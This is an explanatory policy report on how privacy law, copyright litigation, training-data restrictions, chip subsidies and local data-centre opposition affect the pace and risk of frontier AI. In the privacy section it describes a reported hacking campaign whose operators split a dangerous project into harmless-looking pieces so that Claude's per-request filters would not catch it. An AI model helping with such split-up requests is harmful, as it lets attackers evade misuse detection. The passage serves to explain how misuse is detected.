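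The delay kept one source of data out of Meta's models for most of a year but did not hold up the models. Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest open model at that point, in July 2024, during the pause. The delay did affect where Meta offered products. The company said it could not launch its assistant in Europe without training on European posts, but launched it there in March 2025 without having done so. It also refused to license its first image-processing Llama models to companies based in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, though anyone else could download them.

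### What the GDPR did to ordinary firms

Enforcement cases might not reveal a slower effect, in which companies collect less data and therefore build less. The best evidence is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which uses records from a large cloud-computing provider from 2015 to 2021. It compares firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms in the same industries that operated only in the United States. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any difference that opened up after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 was caused by the law.

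Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 25.7 percent less data than the American ones and used 15.4 percent less computation. They therefore stored about 12 percent less data per unit of computation.

Firms' computation fell even though the GDPR does not restrict it. Demirer and colleagues explain the fall with a model in which firms combine data and computation to produce information. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a firm replaces one input with the other when their relative price changes. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.44 for software firms and 0.32 for manufacturers. At 0.44, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of data lowers the ratio of data to computation by only about 4 percent. So when data becomes more expensive, firms mostly cut back on both.

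Firms cut their data use by as much as one would expect if the GDPR had made data 22.4 percent more expensive (28.1 percent for software firms). But they spent only 23 percent of their information budget on data and the rest on computation, so the cost of producing information rose by 3.9 percent. Information is a small part of what firms spend, so total variable costs rose by 0.62 percent in software and by less in the other industries. That amounts to about €18 billion a year across the EU firms in these industries.

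In Gan's model of an AI laboratory that is 18 months from building AI that outperforms experts, a 0.62 percent loss of compute due to privacy costs would delay the laboratory by about a day. If its compute fell by 15.4 percent, as the EU firms' compute did, the delay would be about a month.

Even the one-day estimate may be too high for a frontier developer. The study left out multinationals, which include every leading AI company. It also found smaller cost increases at larger firms and at those that use computation more intensively, and frontier developers tend to be both large and computation-intensive. Frontier models learn mostly from public text, code and material generated by other models, rather than the customer and staff records that make up most of an ordinary firm's data. American laboratories can also train their models in the United States and adjust only the products they sell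 in Europe.

The estimate could also be too low. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the cost figures leave out any effect on innovation. Demirer and colleagues cite other research finding that the GDPR reduced investment in technology start-ups and app development. If the GDPR kept a European company from becoming a frontier developer, a comparison of existing firms would not show it. That seems possible but unlikely to be the main reason Europe is behind, since shortages of capital and computing power would have held back the same company. Without that company, the race would also have one fewer developer, and Europe would have less say over how the others behave.

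### The digital omnibus

The EU is considering whether to loosen these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that amends several digital laws. The part that delays deadlines in the EU AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part on personal data hasn't.

The Council, representing the member states' governments, agreed on its position on 21 October 2026. Ireland's Europe minister said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two can negotiate a final text. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected it to do so in February 2027. On 7 December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in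 the largest party group had paused the Parliament's talks, so that date now looks doubtful.

The Council's text would amend the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many already do, though the legal basis is disputed. Sensitive data could remain in training sets only if it got there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, but would let a company treat records with the names removed as non-personal if it cannot work out whom they describe.

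noyb and KIberblick read the main clause differently. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's rights. KIberblick reads it as still requiring a company to weigh its interests against those of the people affected, since that test is part of legitimate interest. Regulators and courts would have to settle this. The difference probably matters little for frontier capabilities, because the current GDPR has not kept these companies from training. noyb may be right that the change would mostly benefit companies such as Google and Meta, which already hold decades of personal data. If so, the strongest developers would gain a little over newcomers.

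The package would also reduce what regulators learn about security failures. Companies must currently report a breach of personal data unless it is unlikely to cause any risk. Under the Council's text, they would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. The ChatGPT breach in March 2023 prompted Italy to look at OpenAI's training. The effect on catastrophic risk would still be modest, because the GDPR has never required companies to report the theft of a model's weights unless personal data was stolen too.

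### Privacy and the detection of misuse

A filter can block a single dangerous request without storing anything, but it is much less useful against someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign in which the operators had done this with Claude. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's staff spent ten days tracing the accounts and the extent of the operation, which they could not have done if the company had deleted each conversation as soon as it ended.

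Privacy rules encourage companies to delete data. The GDPR requires them to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. If a company keeps logs for only 30 days and an attacker spreads a project over three months, the logs will show only the last third of it. If the attacker also uses several companies' models, those companies need a lawful basis to share information about them.

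Identity checks raise similar problems. Better checks would have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 available to Americans in June 2026, and would make it harder for banned users to return under another name. But they require passports or face scans from millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and those records would also be dangerous if stolen.

The GDPR leaves companies some room to detect and report dangerous users. This weakens the strongest version of the objection, that a rule written to protect ordinary users makes it easier for a terrorist to work unnoticed. The GDPR's preamble accepts network security, fraud prevention, and reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities as legitimate interests. A company can refuse a user's objection to its processing their data if it has compelling grounds, and can keep data that another law requires it to keep. But it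 cannot easily justify keeping every conversation indefinitely in case one turns out to matter.

A few days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI let users switch off their chat history, which kept those chats out of training. It still stored them for 30 days to check for abuse. The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, also asked for more identification of users by telling OpenAI to plan an age verification system. The Council's omnibus text would also make it easier to use biometric data to verify people's identities.

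A company's promises to its customers can limit the data it keeps more than the law does. For businesses that built products on its models, OpenAI's default in 2025 was to keep requests for 30 days, but approved customers could ask it to keep nothing. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but if such a customer's account is stolen, the AI company's investigators may have no history to examine. Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if it had flagged them as violations. This seems a better compromise, since most users' chats are deleted while suspicious ones remain, but it fails when each piece of a harmful project looks innocent and nothing gets flagged. A law requiring companies to keep certain logs for a fixed period, with strict limits on who may read them, would address that problem better than weakening privacy law in general.

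### Surveillance and power

Privacy law may also reduce the danger of mass surveillance by AI. AI makes it easy to read everyone's messages and recognise every face, work that used to require large numbers of informers. A government or company able to do this would be hard to remove from power, and people outside it would have little chance of stopping a reckless AI project.

The GDPR offers some protection. In February 2022 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Clearview AI €20 million. Clearview, an American company, had built a face-recognition database from photos on the web. The Garante also banned it from collecting more images of people in Italy and ordered it to delete those it had. Regulators have had trouble enforcing such orders against a company with no European office, but the rulings deter European police forces and businesses from becoming its customers.

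Privacy law offers the least protection against governments. National security falls outside the GDPR, and police forces have their own, looser rules. The United States has no general federal privacy law. The limit on mass surveillance that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over was only a contract term, which a company under pressure can drop far more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute.

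## Does copyright law hold back dangerous AI?

Copyright claims over training data have cost AI developers far more than privacy claims have, but there is little sign that they have slowed the development of frontier models. Small-scale experiments suggest that developers can do without most unlicensed text, especially when training models to program. A court order to destroy a model, or a law that allowed training only on licensed text, could slow development more.

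### How copyright applies to training

Copyright gives the creator of a text, picture or song the exclusive right to copy it. An AI developer copies works when it downloads them, stores them and trains a model on them, and the finished model may reproduce passages it has memorised. Courts can judge each step separately, so training on books may be lawful even if the company obtained them unlawfully.

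In the United States, most cases depend on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying (including whether it is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the work), the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market.

European law relies on opt-outs. Under a 2019 EU directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Scientific research organisations may copy it even if the owner has opted out. Many website owners signal their opt-out in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the directive's copyright exception did not cover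 song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

### The main rulings

By June 2026 people and companies had filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies, most of them over copyright, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new copyright suits that month.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* has produced the largest payment so far. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and had also bought printed books and scanned them. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library from pirate sites was not. Anthropic settled, and ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026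 to a payment of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. Anthropic can keep its models, but Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that it must destroy the pirated files.

Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* the same week as Alsup's ruling, but on narrower grounds. Judge Vince Chhabria thought training on books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The authors who sued lost because they had not produced evidence of this "market dilution". EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that each decision depended on the facts before the judge.

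The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence had used headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database to build a competing legal search engine. Two of the four fair use factors favoured Ross in the 2025 trial court ruling (Ballard Spahr, 2025), but the judge found that Ross had copied for a commercial product with the same purpose as the original. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026).

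It is unclear how far this ruling reaches. Writing for a rights-holders' group, Madigan (2026) thinks companies like OpenAI have reason to worry, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the court stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A chatbot also competes less directly with a novel than Ross did with Westlaw.

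The next big decision will come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) reports that both sides asked Stein in September to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

### What the payments amount to

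Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was small compared with the damages it risked and with AI companies' spending. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or $72 billion for 482,000 books. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in American data centres, 33 times the settlement. Meta told investors in January 2026 to expect at least $115 billion of capital spending that year, a rate at which it would spend $1.5 billion in less than five days.

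Even a permanent cost on this scale would cause little delay. If a laboratory lost 3 percent of each year's compute to copyright costs, superhuman AI would arrive about five days later in Gan's model of an 18-month path to it.

The OpenAI case could be different. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the *Bartz* price per work, OpenAI would owe $32 billion, though some of the works may not qualify for damages. The New York Times has also asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. Such an order would remove a dangerous model more directly than any payment could. But OpenAI could train a replacement, and would probably have done so anyway by the end of the appeals.

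### Training without unlicensed text

Two experiments from 2025 tested how much less capable a model is when its training data leaves out text the developer has no permission to use. They tested different restrictions, and the effect of a stricter law would depend on which restriction it imposed.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues tested the milder restriction, respecting website opt-outs, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking AI companies' crawlers in January 2025. This cut the number of tokens (words and word fragments) by 8 percent. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another of the same size on the reduced one, using 100 billion tokens for each.

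The model that respected opt-outs averaged 42.8 percent on ten standard tests, and the unrestricted model averaged 42.5. The difference is noise, since it comes entirely from one test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the unrestricted model leads by 41.4 to 41.1. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers from the training data, the average was 42.6. They think the publishers' facts were still elsewhere in the data, partly because other sites republish news articles.

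Medicine was the exception. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens, leaving out sites that had opted out, then trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a wider set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9 percent.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) followed a much stricter rule in *The Common Pile v0.1*, using only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Their collection holds eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, code, patents, court decisions and old books. They used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, and compared them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text.

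| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Short programming problems | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, shorter run | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 36.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 19.9 | 76.2 |
| Comma, longer run | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 44.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 26.1 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 94.5 | 77.0 |

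The scores are percentages. In the test of everyday situations, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Comma did badly at this, perhaps because its training data contained few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies. It did well at programming, though Qwen3, a Chinese model with far more training, beat all the others by a wide margin. The amount and kind of training evidently mattered more for programming than the licence on the text.

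### From small models to the frontier

These models are tiny by current standards, and Fan and colleagues warn that larger ones memorise more. Opt-outs might therefore keep a large model from learning rare facts that a small one would never have learned anyway. Testing small models can also hide the effect of opt-outs, because they may do badly with or without the excluded data. Both models in the main opt-out experiment scored 32 percent on a broad knowledge test where guessing would score 25 percent.

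Quantity is the bigger problem for the stricter rule. After filtering, the Common Pile held about 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues reached two trillion by repeating material, in some cases up to 16 times. Qwen3 trained on 78 times as many tokens as the filtered collection holds. In a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, a model's prediction error is

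L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. Losing 8 percent of the tokens to opt-outs raises the last term by about 2 percent. Cutting the tokens by a factor of 78 makes that term 3.4 times as large. Repeating text recovers part of the loss, and developers could license or buy more, but a rule that allowed only openly licensed text would probably weaken a frontier model noticeably.

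Frontier developers now get much of their progress from material they produce themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the results. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone raised its base model's score on a mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent. Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. Copyright owners have little claim on programming exercises that a company writes for its own models.

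A strict enough law could still affect these methods, because the model that practises the exercises first learned language from other people's text. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of their collection because nobody had established whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce text that is free to use. If courts decided that it cannot, developers would have to rebuild much of their training data, which would set them back far more than any damages so far.

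### Which abilities would a model lose?

Novelists, record labels, newspapers and film studios have brought many of the copyright lawsuits against AI companies. A model trained without their work would write worse fiction, make less convincing pictures and be less accurate about current events. These weaknesses would do little to stop someone from using it to build a weapon or attack a power grid.

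The more dangerous subjects are easier to learn from open sources. Programmers publish a lot of code under licences that allow reuse, and the Comma models were strongest at coding. Many research funders require scientists to publish openly. The Common Pile includes 3.8 million articles from PubMed Central, a medical archive, and another part contains about 1.5 million biology papers. A developer could therefore comply with the strictest copyright law and still train on a lot of virology research.

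The medical gap that Fan and colleagues found is a partial exception, since some medical knowledge is also useful for weapons. But the blocked sites included consumer health pages such as WebMD. They also included BioMed Central, whose journals are open access, so a developer that had to respect the site's opt-out might still get the same papers elsewhere.

Copyright is a poor way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model because it protects the wording of a text, not the facts in it. Filtering training data by subject works better. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The filtering caused no observed loss of other abilities, and 10,000 steps of further training on such texts gave the model little of the missing knowledge.

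### Could restricting data make AI harder to align?

In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022), Matthew Barnett argued that copyright restrictions might do harm even if they slowed AI down. He was replying to people who were worried about extinction and tempted to support artists' campaigns against AI to gain time. He argued that a law that restricts data while compute and algorithms keep improving leads to a different kind of AI, which may be harder to align with the goals its developers intend.

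Barnett imagined a law that limited commercial models to very permissively licensed text, such as works in the public domain. Talking to such a model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. A laboratory might also be unable to get data it needed for alignment research, and a bad set of rules could be hard to replace. If very powerful AI were less than five years away, however, he thought supporting badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible".

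Quintin Pope added in the comments that models pick up human values mainly by imitating people's writing. If copyright law greatly reduces the number of people whose writing a model can learn from, the model may pick up those values less reliably.

Other commenters disagreed. Jsevillamol thought that the data useful for alignment, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, was unlikely to be public, so stricter copyright would not restrict it. Lauro Langosco argued that the clear first effect of any strong restriction is to slow capabilities, while the effects on alignment are more speculative and probably weaker. scasper wrote that the important question is whether a law hinders alignment research more than it hinders risky research, and asked how that could plausibly happen.

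Vanessa Kosoy was less sure. She argued that building an AI safely may take more data and compute than building the same AI carelessly with good algorithms. A limit too low for either would gain time, but if governments then relaxed it gradually, developers would be able to build the careless version before the safe one. A judge deciding whether copying reduced a newspaper's sales has no reason to consider that risk.

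The later experiments weaken Barnett's example. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so a model trained on it would not sound like someone from the 1920s. The results slightly support Pope's concern, because the Comma models were weak on everyday situations. But on a separate test of reasoning about social situations, they matched or beat every model with a similar training budget. Neither test measures values. Developers now also rely heavily on feedback and written principles that they commission or write themselves, which fits Jsevillamol's reply.

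The experiments also weaken Langosco's case, because a restriction as mild as opt-outs barely lowers test scores and so can't slow capabilities much. The disagreement therefore matters mostly for a strict licensing law, which would have larger effects on both sides.

### Rich companies and foreign ones

Stricter copyright would favour companies that can afford lawyers and licences. Ross blamed the cost of its lawsuit when it shut down in 2021, five years before it lost the appeal. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and kept operating. Google and Meta also hold vast collections of their users' videos and posts. Fewer developers would probably reduce catastrophic risk a little. But a start-up that cannot afford licences is rarely close to the frontier, so the race among the leading developers would hardly change.

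Chris_Leong, another commenter on Barnett's post, worried that copyright might slow responsible projects in Western countries while less responsible ones elsewhere continued. Japan and Singapore do allow copying for data analysis on broad terms, and an American judge has little power over a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in the United States.

AI companies have used this difference in their own defence. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones lost fair use. Lidgett (2026) reports in *ROSS Says Anthropic Case Supports 3rd Circ. IP Appeal* that Ross cited arguments from a separate case involving Anthropic to support a link between AI training and national security. OpenAI also quotes a brief filed by the US government to support its own position.

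OpenAI's warning looks exaggerated for anything short of a ban on using unlicensed text. If the cost is a few percent of a developer's budget, it would shorten a lead of about half a year by only days. A ban would be more serious, but Congress could reverse it if American companies began to fall behind.

### What lawsuits and disclosure rules reveal

Lawsuits have forced companies to reveal facts they would otherwise have kept secret. Court documents showed that Meta had downloaded more than 80 terabytes from pirate libraries, and the *Bartz* case revealed the scale of Anthropic's book scanning. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). However, that figure comes from OpenAI's own defense, and the company's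 full brief is under seal.

These facts matter to authors but are little help in judging how dangerous a model is. A safety regulator would want to know how much compute a company used, whether it removed texts on making pathogens, and what the model could do before its safeguards were in place, but lawyers for novelists have no reason to ask about any of this.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template covers the largest datasets, the most heavily used web domains and any use of synthetic data. A California law has required a similar summary since January 2026. A biosecurity researcher could learn from such a summary that a model had trained on a large archive of virology papers, but not which papers the developer had filtered out.

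Copyright also gives developers a reason to disclose less, because copyright owners can use a published list of sources to find out whom to sue. Researchers who publish their data are the most exposed to such lawsuits. Kandpal and colleagues note that legal complaints forced the removal of the Pile, an earlier public collection that included unlicensed text. Outside scientists use such collections to study how models learn and what they memorise, and it is harder for them to study a company's models when the training data is secret.

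## Do chip subsidies and data-centre bans change the risk?

Governments are helping companies build chip factories and data centres, while many towns are voting to keep data centres out. Both policies affect the supply of compute, which developers find harder to replace than training data such as novels or news articles. So far, each has probably sped up or delayed frontier AI by no more than a few weeks, but a national ban on building data centres would delay it much more.

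### What governments pay for

The main American subsidy is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. It provides about $39 billion in grants for chip factories and $11 billion for research, plus a tax credit that now covers 35 percent of what a company invests in a factory. Congress wanted to secure supplies after the pandemic shortages and to depend less on factories in Asia. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that rivalry with China gave President Biden a way to pass expensive industrial policy after much of his social programme had failed in Congress.

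The federal government mostly offers data centres land, permits and electricity. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose slogan was "Winning the Race", aimed to speed up data-centre construction. An executive order that month shortened the review of projects that need more than 100 megawatts, and the Energy Department offered companies four of its own sites. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. States add tax breaks, such as Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which could cost about $3.3 billion, according to research that Ruddock cites in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

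In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", and it has since enlarged the plan. Each gigafactory would hold about 100,000 advanced chips, so that European companies and scientists could train very large models in Europe. If the chips matched Nvidia's H200 and ran at 40 percent of peak speed, one gigafactory could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months, more than four times what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-5. A gigafactory could therefore add another developer near the frontier, although the leading developers will be using more computing power by the time it opens.

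### Do subsidies speed up AI?

A subsidy speeds up AI only if it pays for something companies would not have built anyway. The largest American technology companies will probably invest more than $800 billion in data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The CHIPS Act's factory grants come to less than 5 percent of that, and the government is spreading them over several years. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, was already building in Arizona when Congress passed the act.

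If all this support raised frontier developers' compute by 5 percent, they would reach any given level of compute 13 days sooner. This estimate uses the earlier formula for chip controls and assumes that their compute grows fourfold each year.

The political effect could be larger. In August 2025 the US government turned Intel's grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company, and it has also negotiated a share of revenue from chip sales to China. Officials who considered slowing AI down would have to accept a loss on the government's investments. European governments that had paid for gigafactories would face similar pressure to keep them in use.

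Subsidies could also lower the risk by moving production to places where regulators can inspect it. If the US government wanted to limit training runs, it could count chips more easily at a factory in Arizona than at one abroad. But American export law already covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so the extra control is modest. Domestic factories would matter most if a war or blockade cut off supply from Taiwan, but they would then also sustain AI development that would otherwise have stalled.

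### Conditions on the money

Governments often attach conditions to subsidies. Companies that take CHIPS Act grants cannot expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. Those that asked for more than $150 million had to plan for their workers' child care and agree to share unexpectedly high profits. If officials can ask chipmakers to plan for child care, they could presumably also ask for something that makes AI safer.

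None of these conditions concerns the safety of AI models. The individual contracts are only partly public, so one of them might contain a safety condition. But it would have little effect on a company like TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs and does not train frontier models. It would be more useful to require chip designers to include a feature that reports a chip's location.

Data centres offer a better opportunity to impose conditions on AI developers, because the tenant may be training a frontier model on the site. In January 2025, President Biden issued an order that offered federal land for large AI data centres. Companies that built there would have had to meet security standards and have the national-security implications of their models assessed. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before anyone had built a data centre under it.

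Trump's Action Plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related money, which discourages states from regulating. It also says that research institutions with federal funding should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This would make it harder to build a pathogen with a model's help.

The leading companies have plenty of money, so they could turn down a grant with burdensome conditions. It is much harder for them to do without electricity and permits. A safety condition attached to federal land access or faster permits would therefore probably have more effect than one attached to a cash subsidy.

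Governments have also used public compute to support safety research. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme that gives academics access to computers, devoted its first call for proposals in 2024 to safe and trustworthy AI. Britain promised its AI Security Institute priority access to public supercomputers, the largest of which has about 5,400 advanced chips. That is enough for serious experiments on mid-sized models, but a tiny fraction of what a planned gigafactory would have.

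### Why towns are refusing data centres

Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise and loss of land. One resident quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that utility customers, not the developer, end up paying for new infrastructure. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Uko reports in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026) that President Trump said communities that oppose data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

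On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), though Ruddock counts 13 states. Only one town sided with the industry. In Ohio, all ten cities and villages that voted on bans on large data centres passed them, several with about 70 percent of the vote or more. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns.

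The elections also changed who will make the rules. Democrats won control of Georgia's utility regulator for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which utility bills were a major issue. Ruddock notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on new data centres.

### State moratoria

New York was the first state to adopt a moratorium. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more, until officials finish a study of their effects on the grid, water, air and local communities. She expects the study to take about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed end date.

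The order is narrower than a bill New York's legislature had passed, which would have stopped permits for data centres above 20 MW for a year. The order does not affect local permits or applications already complete, and it exempts research facilities, including the state's own AI computing consortium, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts (GW) of large new loads to New York's grid, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), though they would never have built all of it.

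Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres in the spring, but the governor vetoed it. The moratorium would have had almost no effect, since companies planned less than 5 MW of capacity there. Texas matters far more, because it has some of the largest AI data centres in the country. Heatmap reported in October that a state-level moratorium had stalled projects there. The effect on frontier developers depends on whether it stops sites already under construction.

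### The Sanders bill and its rival

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction of AI data centres across the country and ban upgrades to existing ones. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and other sites above 20 MW that have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI.

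The reasons given for the AI Data Center Moratorium Act are much closer to those of safety advocates. The bill's findings cite Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the bill would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

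Under the bill, construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share AI's economic gains with workers and prevent data centres from raising household bills. The conditions also include union jobs, a local veto and an end to public subsidies for data centres. Judging by its text and coverage, the bill is motivated partly by safety and partly by labour and consumer concerns.

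The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither chamber has passed its version, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

A Senate bill that responds differently to the same complaints has much more support. It would make data centres pay for their own power and grid upgrades, and would also speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on it, though the vote was procedural (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). If the bill becomes law and residents believe it protects them from higher electricity bills, companies may be able to build faster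 than before. People who oppose data centres because of their electricity bills may stop once somebody else pays, so they are uncertain allies for anyone who wants to slow AI.

### How much capacity has opposition blocked?

Developers cancelled at least $260 billion of American data-centre projects after local opposition in the first nine months of 2026, half of it in the third quarter, according to Heatmap. The climate company Relae found 16 cancellations due to opposition in that quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). McLaren, in *Data center cancellations double* (2026), puts the investment at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for the quarter. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because developers disclose the expected cost of only about 60 percent of projects.

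Meanwhile, data-centre construction continues on a large scale. S&P Global expects American data centres to draw 82.3 GW from utilities in 2026, about 18 GW (28 percent) more than in 2025.

Cancelled projects are a poor measure of lost capacity, because it costs little to announce a data centre. By April 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 410 GW of large loads to the main Texas grid, which has never supplied more than about 85 GW. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that nearly all the cancellations are of speculative projects, which often had no equipment on order and no agreement with a utility. Over six months, they changed their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent for data centres that the biggest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than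 5 percent for rented ones.

SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to investors and the industry, and its analysts wrote in June, before the surge in cancellations. But they check sites against satellite images and local filings, which are better evidence than press releases. The contrary claim comes from Sightline Climate, another research firm, which found that up to 11 GW of the capacity planned worldwide for 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline also blamed shortages of power and grid equipment, so even if its figures were right, local opposition would explain only part of the delay.

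Opposition can still delay a serious project. Oracle told investors that a campus in New Mexico, part of the Stargate programme to supply OpenAI, would be ready in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it to be ready in 2029. The campus needs a new gas pipeline, but the state refused to let it cross state land. Regulators also received about 7,155 public comments on the campus's power plants.

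### Where the projects go

A developer that expects to lose a vote often withdraws and applies in a county more likely to approve the project, or changes the design and applies again. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe large companies buying land in several places so that they can continue a project elsewhere if they abandon one site. Some companies now generate their own power from gas, which avoids the wait for a grid connection but can attract new opposition.

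Companies can also build abroad. OpenAI and its partners are already building a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi. Building abroad would not reduce the compute available to an American developer, but it could make model weights harder to protect and give American regulators less access. The US government could prevent it by refusing export licences for the chips. The Sanders bill would go further and ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws.

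### What the delay amounts to

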